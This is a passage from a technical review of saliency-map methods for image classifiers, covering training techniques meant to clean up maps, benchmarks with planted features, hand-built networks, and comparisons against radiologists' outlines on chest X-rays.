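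| L1 norm, ε = 0.05 | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.10 | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.35 | 3.24 | 87.67 |

A mild L1 penalty improved all three measures. Stronger penalties made the maps even sparser, but DiffROAR fell almost to its ordinary level and accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Tuning the penalty for sparsity alone would have selected the L1 network with the worst DiffROAR and accuracy of the three.

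Gong and colleagues say that their method does not reduce fidelity, unlike zeroing small values in a finished map. In their tests, such zeroing lowered a removal score by 3% after 20 removal steps and by 36% after 100. But their method preserves fidelity only in the sense that its output is still the plain gradient, which may itself rank features wrongly. The loss from zeroing would also be expected to grow once the test has removed all the non-zero pixels, because the remaining pixels are tied.

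They also retrained networks from different random starts, with about a tenth of the training data exchanged. The maps from adversarially trained networks were more alike across these runs than the smoothed maps from ordinary networks. This makes comparisons between training methods more reliable. Their test with shuffled labels is less informative, because the adversarially trained network gave the same prediction for every picture and its map was therefore zero everywhere. The original version of this test requires a network that has memorised the shuffled labels.

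### Attacking only the low-gradient pixels

Ordinary adversarial training also disturbs the pixels that carry the evidence, which may be one reason why it lowers accuracy. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, leave those pixels alone. Their method, saliency constrained adaptive adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by absolute gradient and select the lowest share q.
2. Find the changes to these pixels, each no larger than ε, that alter the class probabilities most.
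3. Adjust the weights to reduce the usual loss plus a penalty for the difference between the two predictions.
4. After a warm-up period, raise q for this picture if the network still classifies the altered version correctly, and lower it otherwise.

To test the maps, Xu and colleagues replaced regions with random pixels, up to a fifth of the picture, and averaged the fall in the prediction score. They did this once starting with the lowest-ranked regions and once with the highest-ranked. Their main measure of faithfulness was the second average divided by the first. They published the ratio and the average for the lowest-ranked regions, and multiplying the two gives the average for the highest-ranked regions. These are the results for the plain gradient on ResNet-18:

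| Dataset and training | Fall, lowest-ranked first | Published ratio | Fall, highest-ranked first | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.220 | 2.18 | 0.48 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, guided | 0.0146 | 17.1 | 0.25 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SCAAT | 0.00018 | 960 | 0.17 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0852 | 3.84 | 0.33 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet, guided | 0.0421 | 5.13 | 0.22 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet, SCAAT | 0.00098 | 321 | 0.31 | 68.2 |

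The ratio rose more than 400-fold on CIFAR-10, entirely because of the lowest-ranked regions. Replacing the highest-ranked regions did less damage than in the ordinary network. The result still reflects a real change in what the network relies on, because random replacement disturbs the input much more than the small changes used in training. It also means that the bottom of the ranking is accurate for the new network, but it is no evidence that the top improved.

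As in guided training, choosing pixels by gradient can select ones the network uses, but the effect on training is different. In the earlier saturated function, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.01·x₂ at (2, 2), the method would select x₁ because its gradient is zero. Moving x₁ by a small ε does not change the output, so the penalty is zero and the network keeps using x₁. This avoids the harm that guided training can do by replacing x₁ with a much lower value, but the map still wrongly shows x₁ as irrelevant.

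Training with SCAAT took about 2.5 times as long as usual, or 1.4 times as long with a one-step attack. SCAAT slightly improved classification of lymph-node tissue scans, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.928 to 0.933.

### Smoothing the internal feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues kept ordinary adversarial training but added a block inside the network. The block blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. This changes the function that makes the prediction, which blurring a finished heatmap does not do.

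The table gives their results for the plain gradient. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's output, and lower is better. The ROAD score is the average drop in the network's output as the removal test deletes the highest-ranked pixels, and higher is better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Output instability | ROAD score |
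|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
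| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, though only slightly on Imagenette. It also raised output instability on all three. Smoothing reversed about 65% of that rise on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on Imagenette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10.

The increase in instability may not be as bad as it sounds. The measure is

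‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖,

where φ is the map, z is the vector of logits and x′ is the nearby input that gives the highest value without changing the predicted class. Adversarial training is meant to keep the outputs steady, which shrinks the denominator. If the map changes by 10% while the logits move by 0.05, the ratio is 2. If the map changes by only 6% while the logits move by 0.02, it is 3, although the map has become steadier. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so a score that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. Sparse maps contain many such tiny scores. Bhusal and colleagues did find that adversarial training made maps more stable when they added random noise to the input, and smoothing improved this further.

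The faithfulness scores changed little, except that smoothing raised one score on Imagenette from 0.13 to 0.19. For integrated gradients, smoothing lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. As with guided training, a higher score may be partly due to the network being easier to disrupt.

Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by almost 30 on Imagenette with smoothing. The network gained little robustness on Imagenette, where accuracy under attack reached only 13.5%. Smoothing changes both the map and the network, but these tests are more informative about the map. None of them measured whether the network had stopped using input that carries no evidence about the label.

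The choice of filter also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter reduced the instability of the plain gradient to 10.01, below the ordinary network's, but raised the instability of integrated gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

### Filtering the gradients used for learning

*Gradient Mask* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was inspired by lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells suppress their neighbours and so sharpen the contrast between strong and weak signals. The method masks gradients during training, not while computing a saliency map. It masks the gradients of the loss with respect to the feature maps, and training uses these gradients to update the network's weights.

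At each position in a layer, the method measures the size of the gradient across a group of feature maps. It then applies a filter shaped like a Mexican hat, which responds where the gradient differs sharply from its surroundings. The half of the positions with the weakest response have their gradients set to zero before backpropagation continues. A simplified filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) turns the row

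1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1

into 0, 0, −4, 8, −4, 0, 0 (treating the values beyond each end as 1). A uniform row of fives gives zero everywhere, so the method can discard strong gradients in the middle of a large, evenly important region.

Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.5% to 76.01% on ImageNet. Without the Mexican-hat filter, masking the positions with the smallest gradients reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 75.86%, below that of ordinary training. The improvement on CIFAR-100 therefore depended on the filter and not just on dropping small gradients.

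It is less clear that the network learned to ignore irrelevant input. The full picture still passes through the network, and zeroing a gradient stops that position from affecting the weight update but does not penalise the response there. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that learns from an object can still respond to the background. Jiang and colleagues found that the network withstood a one-step attack and the removal of small weights better than an ordinary one, but neither test isolates the effect of irrelevant pixels.

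Their main saliency evidence comes from a different use of the Mexican-hat filter. They applied it to the gradients of a prediction at several layers and summed the results to make a new heatmap, LI-Map. They drew a box around the top 15% of pixels and compared it with a box that a person had drawn around the object. The overlap, as a share of the total area the two boxes covered, was 0.50 for LI-Map and 0.44 for Grad-CAM on the PASCAL VOC photographs, and 0.49 and 0.46 on ImageNet.

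This is fragile evidence of localisation, because one stray pixel can enlarge the box. It also compares two ways of making a map, so it can't show how masked training changed the network. LI-Map passed a randomisation test, but Jiang and colleagues reported no removal test.

They came closer to testing reliance when they blurred the regions the filter marked as unimportant and trained an existing network further on these images. The network then performed better on images with blurred backgrounds. This improvement came from altering the input during training, and it applies to the same kind of blur used in that training.

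### Predicting from a masked picture

A more direct way to stop a network from using part of a picture is to hide that part before classification. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train two networks together. One looks at the picture and produces a mask M with values between 0 and 1. The other, a ResNet-18, classifies both the original picture x and the masked version

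M·x + (1 − M)·N,

where N is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the picture. The training cost rewards correct predictions for both versions, similar internal representations of the two, smooth masks and mask values near 0 or 1.

The mask serves as the saliency map. If M is 0 at a pixel, the classifier never receives that pixel's value, so the pixel cannot contribute directly to the masked prediction. No gradient map guarantees this. The pixel can still contribute indirectly, because the network that makes the mask takes the whole image as input and can pass information to the classifier through the mask's shape.

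*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when two such networks train together, the choice of visible pixels can encode the class. With ten classes and at least ten pixels, the first network could reveal only pixel 1 for class 1, only pixel 2 for class 2 and so on. The second could then predict the class from the position of the visible pixel without using its value. Adding noise to the masks during training makes such codes harder to learn, as *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes.

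The problem can also arise without such an obvious code. *Hide&Seek* (2026) considers "switch features", which determine which other features matter. Suppose the label depends on x₂ when x₁ is positive and on x₃ when x₁ is negative. The first network can read x₁ and reveal only x₂ or x₃, whichever the label depends on. The prediction is correct, but the mask leaves out x₁, even though the label also depends on it.

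Formby and colleagues' smooth masks make it harder to encode information pixel by pixel, but the mask's outline could still carry information. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did for removal masks, would show how much. Partly hidden pixels can also pass information to the classifier. With M at 0.1, a patch one standard deviation brighter than average still adds 0.1 standard deviations to the classifier's input. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to 0.09 standard deviations, so the classifier could still detect the patch.

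On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.22% accuracy, while Formby and colleagues' classifier reached 69.76% on original pictures and 68.02% on masked ones. Masking lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller pictures. There, the ordinary classifier reached 75.47%, while theirs reached 73.81% on original pictures and 67.04% on masked ones.

They also pasted ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds. The ordinary network reached 57.23% accuracy on these images, and the new classifier reached 59.97% with masks and 57.31% without them. The new classifier thus seems to rely less on backgrounds than the ordinary network, but only with masks. A hospital that used the unmasked prediction for its better accuracy would lose this benefit.

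A separate test is therefore needed to check whether the mask explains the unmasked prediction. Formby and colleagues added or deleted pixels in the mask's order in 500 ImageNet pictures, filling the gaps with the same kind of noise, and compared the results with those of an occlusion map. The area under the insertion curve (higher is better) was 57.46% for the mask and 57.20% for occlusion. The area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 16.01% for the mask and 18.66% for occlusion.

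These averages don't show that the mask was worse than occlusion at finding the most influential pixels. For roughly the first 20% of pixels, the occlusion order changed the prediction faster. The mask then did better, but on the insertion test occlusion led again once about 60% of the pixels were restored. On the deletion test, both curves eventually fell to zero at a similar rate. The classifier had also trained on pictures with noise in the places that the mask hides, which gives the mask an advantage when the test recreates similar pictures.

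Formby and colleagues say that their masks show features sufficient for a prediction, not every feature that contributed to it. They treat agreement between the masked and unmasked predictions as strong evidence that the highlighted region was enough for the decision. But suppose a bird's head and the branch it sits on are each enough to identify the species, and the mask keeps only the head. The two predictions will agree even if the classifier relies mainly on the branch when given the whole picture. Replacing the branch in the unmasked picture and measuring how much the prediction changes would reveal that reliance.

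## Tests on data whose relevant features are known

When a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a bird, nobody knows in advance whether it relies on the bird's head or on the branch, so a saliency map can't be checked against a known answer. Some researchers therefore use data in which they have planted a feature that determines the label, as in Ismail and colleagues' synthetic time series and Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST, or they write the network's weights by hand.

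### When the network ignores the planted rule

A planted rule fixes which features are enough to predict the label. If any one of several features would be enough, the network may use only some of them. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which one feature was supposed to matter more than another. Some methods were more likely than others to attribute importance to the wrong features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that a network trained to classify backgrounds can rely on the background alone, even if the object in front also matches the label. In that case, a map that does not highlight the object may be correct.

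They found the same problem in a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds, where Adebayo and colleagues had expected the network to use only the background. A network trained on it was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both.

The network that Zhang and colleagues describe as ignoring its central objects comes from a tiny experiment, with one training image per class. They tested it on images containing only the edge objects, where it got both right, and only the central objects, where it got one of two right. This shows that the central objects weren't enough for a correct answer, but not that the network ignored them. Suppose its score is

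2e + c + 1.5,

where e and c are +1 or −1 depending on the class of the edge and central objects, and 0 if the object is missing. A positive score means the first class. This network classifies both full images and both edge-only images correctly. The central objects alone give scores of 2.5 and 0.5, so it puts both in the first class and is right half the time, although the central object clearly affects its output.

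### Forcing the network to use a feature

Zhou and colleagues make the planted feature necessary by spoiling the others:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability r, otherwise swapping it. A classifier that relies on the original picture can then expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).
2. Alter part of every picture whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark.
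3. Train a network on the altered pictures and keep it if its accuracy is well above the limit.

With r = 0.5, the bird is useless for predicting the label, so a network that uses only the bird is limited to 50% accuracy. The probability that a classifier would reach 95% on 200 test pictures by guessing is below 10⁻⁴³, so a network that reaches 95% must be using the alteration. The correct region also has to include places where an alteration could have appeared. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative picture by the empty space at the top.

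Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For the networks that did, they measured the share of the total absolute score that fell in the correct region, which they expected to be close to 100%. No method achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by comparing outputs with and without it in many combinations of features. It put 69% of the score on regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, so a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did worse than SHAP on average. The comparison didn't include Guided Backpropagation.

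A low share doesn't necessarily mean that a map is unfaithful, though. Suppose the planted feature is a single pixel m, and the network computes

f = 10m + 0.01·(x₁ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₀),

where every input is +1 or −1 at random. The sum over the other pixels has a standard deviation of 1, so m decides practically every prediction. The gradient ranks m first, with a score 1,000 times that of any other pixel. But the other scores add up to 100, so m has only 10/110, or 9%, of the total. Setting small values to zero would raise this to 100% without improving the position of m in the ranking. The measure therefore favours masked maps even when the original ranking was already right.

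### Shapes on a noisy background

Zhou and colleagues also expect a good network's saliency map not to highlight features that are independent of the label, because relying on them would make the network less accurate. Suppressor variables are an exception, and *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents a benchmark designed around them. For each task, the benchmark has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains T-shaped or L-shaped pieces made of four square blocks, like those in Tetris, which the network has to use to identify the class.

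The tests use four classification tasks. In the simplest, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In the second, the shapes scale the background instead of adding to it, and in the third, their position and rotation vary. In the last, every picture contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

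The background is independent noise at every pixel, smooth noise in which neighbouring pixels are similar, or a photograph. Smooth noise creates suppressor variables. A pixel beside the shape carries no evidence about the class, but it shows roughly how bright the background is under the shape, and the network can subtract that brightness to detect the shape more easily.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on three kinds of network, keeping only networks with at least 80% accuracy. They compared the maps with a random map, two edge detectors and the picture itself. Popular methods were often not significantly better than the random map or the edge detectors, and different kinds of network produced very different maps.

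Whether this is a failure of faithfulness depends on the background. Clark and colleagues define a feature as important only if it is associated with the label, statistically or by construction, so any score on a suppressor counts as an error. But a network may use suppressors, so a faithful map can be marked down on smooth backgrounds. Independent noise is the fairer test of faithfulness because it avoids this conflict, since a background pixel then carries no information about its neighbours.

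The task with matching shapes also shows a weakness of the covariance maps that Haufe and colleagues proposed for linear models. Each shape is lighter in half of the pictures in each class, so its brightness does not covary with a correct prediction. The covariance map of a perfect classifier would therefore be blank, even though the class depends on both shapes.

Clark and colleagues' measures allow for some of the uncertainty about what the network learned. One measure is the share of a map's total score that falls on the shapes, which doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of a shape. In the simplest task, the two shapes cover at least an eighth of the picture, so a uniform map gets at least 12.5%.

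Researchers still use the benchmark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) combines it with brain scans containing artificial lesions, where the lesions and the background are more irregular. It tunes each method on validation images before scoring on test images, so that a poor default setting doesn't lower a method's score. But the correct answer is still the location of the planted feature, and a method can improve its score by hiding a suppressor that the network uses.

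### Writing the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the question of what a network has learned by not training it. In their main task, each image contains patches in four colours, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. They chose weights that make it count the pixels exactly. A detector for the number 5, for example, is

I₅(x) = ReLU(I₍>₄₎(x) − I₍>₅₎(x)), where I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

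The detector outputs 1 at x = 5 and 0 at every other whole number. Three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values, together recognise one colour. Every pixel of the winning colour supports the prediction equally, every pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and the background has no effect.

Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation highlighted most of the pixels that supported the prediction but none of those that counted against it. Grad-CAM also highlighted too much of the surroundings, because its coarse map blurred when enlarged to the size of the image. Integrated gradients improved greatly when the baseline was the background colour, (20, 20, 20), instead of black, although the two colours look almost the same.

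A second network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, 30 by default. Zhang and colleagues went through the pixels in the order given by each saliency map and recorded the share of white pixels found so far. The table shows the area under the curve for this share and for the share not yet found.

| Map | Found (higher is better) | Not yet found (lower is better) |
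|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.902 | 0.098 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.883 | 0.117 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Integrated gradients got the best possible score. Guided Backpropagation lost points by marking black pixels inside the patches, which don't affect the count.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, but the number detector is simple enough that both results can be worked out. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 5, then falls back to 0 between 5 and 6. At exactly 5 it has a corner, where most software returns a slope of 1. The plain gradient therefore marks the pixel, but wrongly implies that a higher value would raise the output. SmoothGrad averages slopes of +1 and −1 that occur equally often, so the pixel's score is zero, apart from sampling error. As with the earlier function sin(10x), the output rises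 and falls over too small a range of inputs for the averaged gradient to detect.

The hand-written network can also be used to check the removal tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by how well their maps matched the correct answer, then compared this ranking with the results of three common tests. One of these, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of N pixels and correlates the change in output with the removed pixels' total score. They made the comparison on the plain network and on a version that behaves unpredictably when given an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. The table gives their published rank correlations and the values recalculated from the rankings in the appendix. The published and recalculated values don't match.

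| Test | Unpredictable, published | Plain, published | Unpredictable, recalculated | Plain, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both sets of figures support the conclusion that unfamiliar colours make the tests less reliable, but they differ on how much less reliable and on which test is best. The correlations are rough because there are only eight methods.

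Hand-written networks lack the meaningless variation that training leaves in saliency maps. Tests on them can show that a method misses a feature, but not whether smoothing removes this variation from a trained network's map.

### A patch that never changes

Kim and colleagues placed a random patch in the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. Unlike a planted rule, the patch carries no information about the label. Accuracy on the test images was 73.1% with the patch and 74.6% without it. Rectified Gradient did better than the plain gradient on the total scores inside the patch, but Kim and colleagues published these scores as boxplots without exact figures.

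Masking Noisy Gradients in Saliency Maps uses the same patch in every image, which affects how the results should be interpreted. A linear model would add w·x for the photograph and v·p for the patch. Because p never changes, v·p is the same for every image. The patch has 100 pixels with three colour values each, so v has 300 weights, but the training images constrain only v·p. Changing v in any of the 299 directions orthogonal to p doesn't affect the predictions.

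Training by gradient descent wouldn't correct this. Every update to v is a multiple of p, so the weights keep their random starting values in those 299 directions, unless the training method also shrinks weights. Those leftover values would appear in the map as speckle on the patch. Kim and colleagues' network is more complicated, because it applies the same filters to the patch and the photograph. But its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, and training is unlikely to make that layer ignore a signal that never varies.

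Using a different random patch in each image would be a stronger test. In the linear model, a non-zero v would then add a different random amount to every score and make the predictions worse, so training would push v towards zero.

Kim and colleagues took their result as evidence against the proposal that the noise accurately reflects what the network uses. The result shows that a pixel can have a non-zero gradient without helping the network tell images apart, but such a gradient can still accurately describe the pixel's effect on the output. To measure the patch's influence, they could have put a different random patch in the test images and counted how many predictions changed.

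Rectified Gradient's low score is also hard to interpret because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) criticises the method's maps for depending on the brightness of the input. Kim and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a medium-grey pixel gets a score near zero whatever its gradient.

### How much of a map comes from the random start

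If training leaves parts of the gradient undetermined, they should differ between networks that learned the same task. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette from different random starting weights. All of them reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image, they calculated

‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

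where μ is the average of the 30 gradient maps and σ contains the standard deviation of each pixel across them. The ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 1.7 times as large as what they had in common. Across the datasets, the average ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. In some images, two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas.

SmoothGrad maps looked cleaner but still varied between networks. In another comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so other random choices during training, such as the order of the images, also contributed to the variation. Woerl and colleagues took gradients of the logits, so part of the variation may come from a term that, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed, can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities.

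Each map can still be accurate about its own network. Woerl and colleagues average the maps of tens of networks to learn about the data, for example which parts of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output, so the averaged map explains the networks as a group. Someone who needs to know why one network made a decision would lose information by averaging.

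The constant patch suggests how ordinary photographs could produce similar speckle. Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same value. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the functions 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 5.5x₁ − 4.5x₂ give the same output, but the second has a much rougher gradient. If the pixels differ by 0.01, the outputs of the two functions differ by only 0.05, so the training images do little to rule out the rougher one. Smoothing the map would then remove a part of the gradient that hardly affects the model's output on real photographs. But some photographs have fine detail that matters, and smoothing removes the response to that as well.

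### A correction for DNA sequences

In genomics, the direction that the data leave undetermined is known exactly. Networks that read DNA usually represent each position by four inputs, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. The input for the letter that is present is 1 and the others are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. The four inputs therefore always add up to 1, and a network can add the term

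c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

to its output without changing any prediction, because the bracket is always zero. This term adds c to all four gradients at that position. No amount of training data can determine c, so its value depends on accidents such as the starting weights.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Interpretations of Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position from each of them. For example, if the letter present is A and the gradients are (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average is 0.6 and the corrected gradients are (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1).

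The correction does not change what the gradient predicts for real sequences. Replacing A with C lowers the input for A from 1 to 0 and raises the input for C from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in output is the gradient for C minus the gradient for A. This is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 before the correction and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 after it.

It can still change which positions stand out. The table shows three positions where the letter present is A.

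| Gradient for A, C, G, T | Score of A before | Score of A after | Predicted change if another letter replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (0.5, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The uncorrected map ranks the third position last, although a substitution there would have the largest predicted effect. It also gives a substantial score to the second position, where the letter makes no difference. The corrected scores rank all three positions correctly.

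Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic sequences containing planted motifs, short patterns of letters that determine the label. The corrected maps matched the planted motifs more closely than the uncorrected maps did. A network may not have learned every motif, but this matters less here than in comparisons between networks, because both maps describe the same network.

Thresholding has no comparable justification. Setting every value below 0.6 to zero would turn the first gradient into (0.9, 0, 0, 0). The predicted effect of replacing A would then more than double, from −0.4 to −0.9, even though the network had not changed. A threshold discards values because they are small, whereas the correction discards a component because its effect cannot be observed with any valid sequence. That component can be large, and in the first position its vector is about 3.5 times as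 long as the one that remains.

No such exact rule holds for photographs, so projecting their gradients onto the directions in which real images vary requires estimating those directions. Even for DNA, the correction removes only one source of error. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough for the prediction, the output may be flat around both. The four gradients at each position in the copies are then zero, and subtracting their average leaves them at zero.

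## Comparison with expert annotation

Researchers usually check saliency maps of medical scans against an expert's outline of the disease, because the scans rarely come with a planted feature or a hand-written rule to check against. They count a map as better when more of it falls inside the outline. This measures localisation, which can improve without any gain in faithfulness. Better overlap with the outline is still one of the most common arguments for cleaner maps, and several training methods now use the outlines to change what a network responds to.

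### Three measures of overlap

The *pointing game* counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region. *Intersection over union* (IoU) keeps the pixels that score above some threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both the kept region and the marked region by the number in at least one of them. *Relevance mass* is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the marked region.

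Suppose a picture has eight pixels and a radiologist marked pixels 3 to 5:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The highest score is at pixel 7, which is unmarked, so the result is a miss in the pointing game. A threshold of half the highest score keeps pixels 3, 4 and 7. Two of these are marked, and the kept and marked regions together cover four pixels, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. The relevance mass is 8/15, or 53%.

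Zeroing the scores below 2 would raise the relevance mass to 58%. Raising the IoU threshold to 80% of the highest score halves the IoU to 0.25 without changing the map. None of the three calculations uses the network's output, so the results would be the same whether the network ignored pixel 7 or based its whole decision on it.

### Saliency maps and radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and three others marked the same images independently to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally located findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and on those with complicated shapes.

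In an earlier version of the study, the network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The network may have relied on something else in the image, in which case the map may have been right, or it may have used the device and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the network or the saliency method was at fault.

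*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used the same radiologists' markings with newly trained networks. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The convolutional network's result also depended heavily on the disease, ranging across the study's three sites from 96% for enlarged hearts at one site to 5% for thickening of the lung lining at another.

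An enlarged heart is easy to locate because the heart is always in roughly the same place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* shows how well position alone can locate abnormalities. It compares eight saliency methods with the average of all the annotations in the training and validation data, which gives every patient the same map. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map covers the marked pixels and few others.

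| Finding | Eight saliency methods | Average annotation | Network trained to locate the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024–0.224 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160–0.519 | 0.465 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the average annotation. XRAI failed the study's randomisation test, although that test used structural similarity, which tends to penalise smooth maps. Smoothing did not help localisation here. SmoothGrad located collapsed lungs no better with a trained network than with random weights, and located pneumonia better with random weights.

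Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, built a stricter control for position. Qiu drew a box around the high-scoring part of each map, then moved it to a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the picture. If a map shows where the disease is, its original box should beat the best of the three moved boxes.

For most findings, the saliency maps did not beat the moved boxes. On ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of X-rays, Grad-CAM and the related class activation mapping beat the boxes on two to four of seven findings. Qiu left out an eighth, enlarged hearts, because a fixed box met the loosest criterion in every picture. On the Stanford X-rays, the two methods succeeded on two or three findings out of seven to ten, depending on the measure. Radiologists succeeded on four to seven out of seven or eight, so the task was possible.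 Their result varied partly because the two groups of radiologists drew outlines of different sizes. When Qiu used the second group as the reference instead of the first, the radiologists' best result fell from seven findings to four.

The threshold used to draw the boxes also had a large effect. With class activation mapping and the usual threshold of half the map's range, the typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. A box that size can't have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17, even if it contains the whole annotation. Raising the threshold to 70% shrank the boxes to about twice the annotation's size. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, while the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%. A paper could therefore report either an improvement or a decline for the same maps, depending on its IoU cutoff.

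Qiu's most informative comparison for faithfulness is with a map made without the classifier. A separate network trained without disease labels scores how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. Averaged over the findings, 50% of this map's boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was significantly better in two of three training runs, so the methods aren't equivalent. Still, this map found the disease about as often as the maps that are supposed to explain the classifier.

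Multiplying this map by the class activation map improved the overlap further. Qiu also covered parts of the picture and recorded how the classifier's score changed. But of the three maps Qiu compared, the combined map matched these changes worst. A sharper map had similarly scored worse in the breast MRI study.

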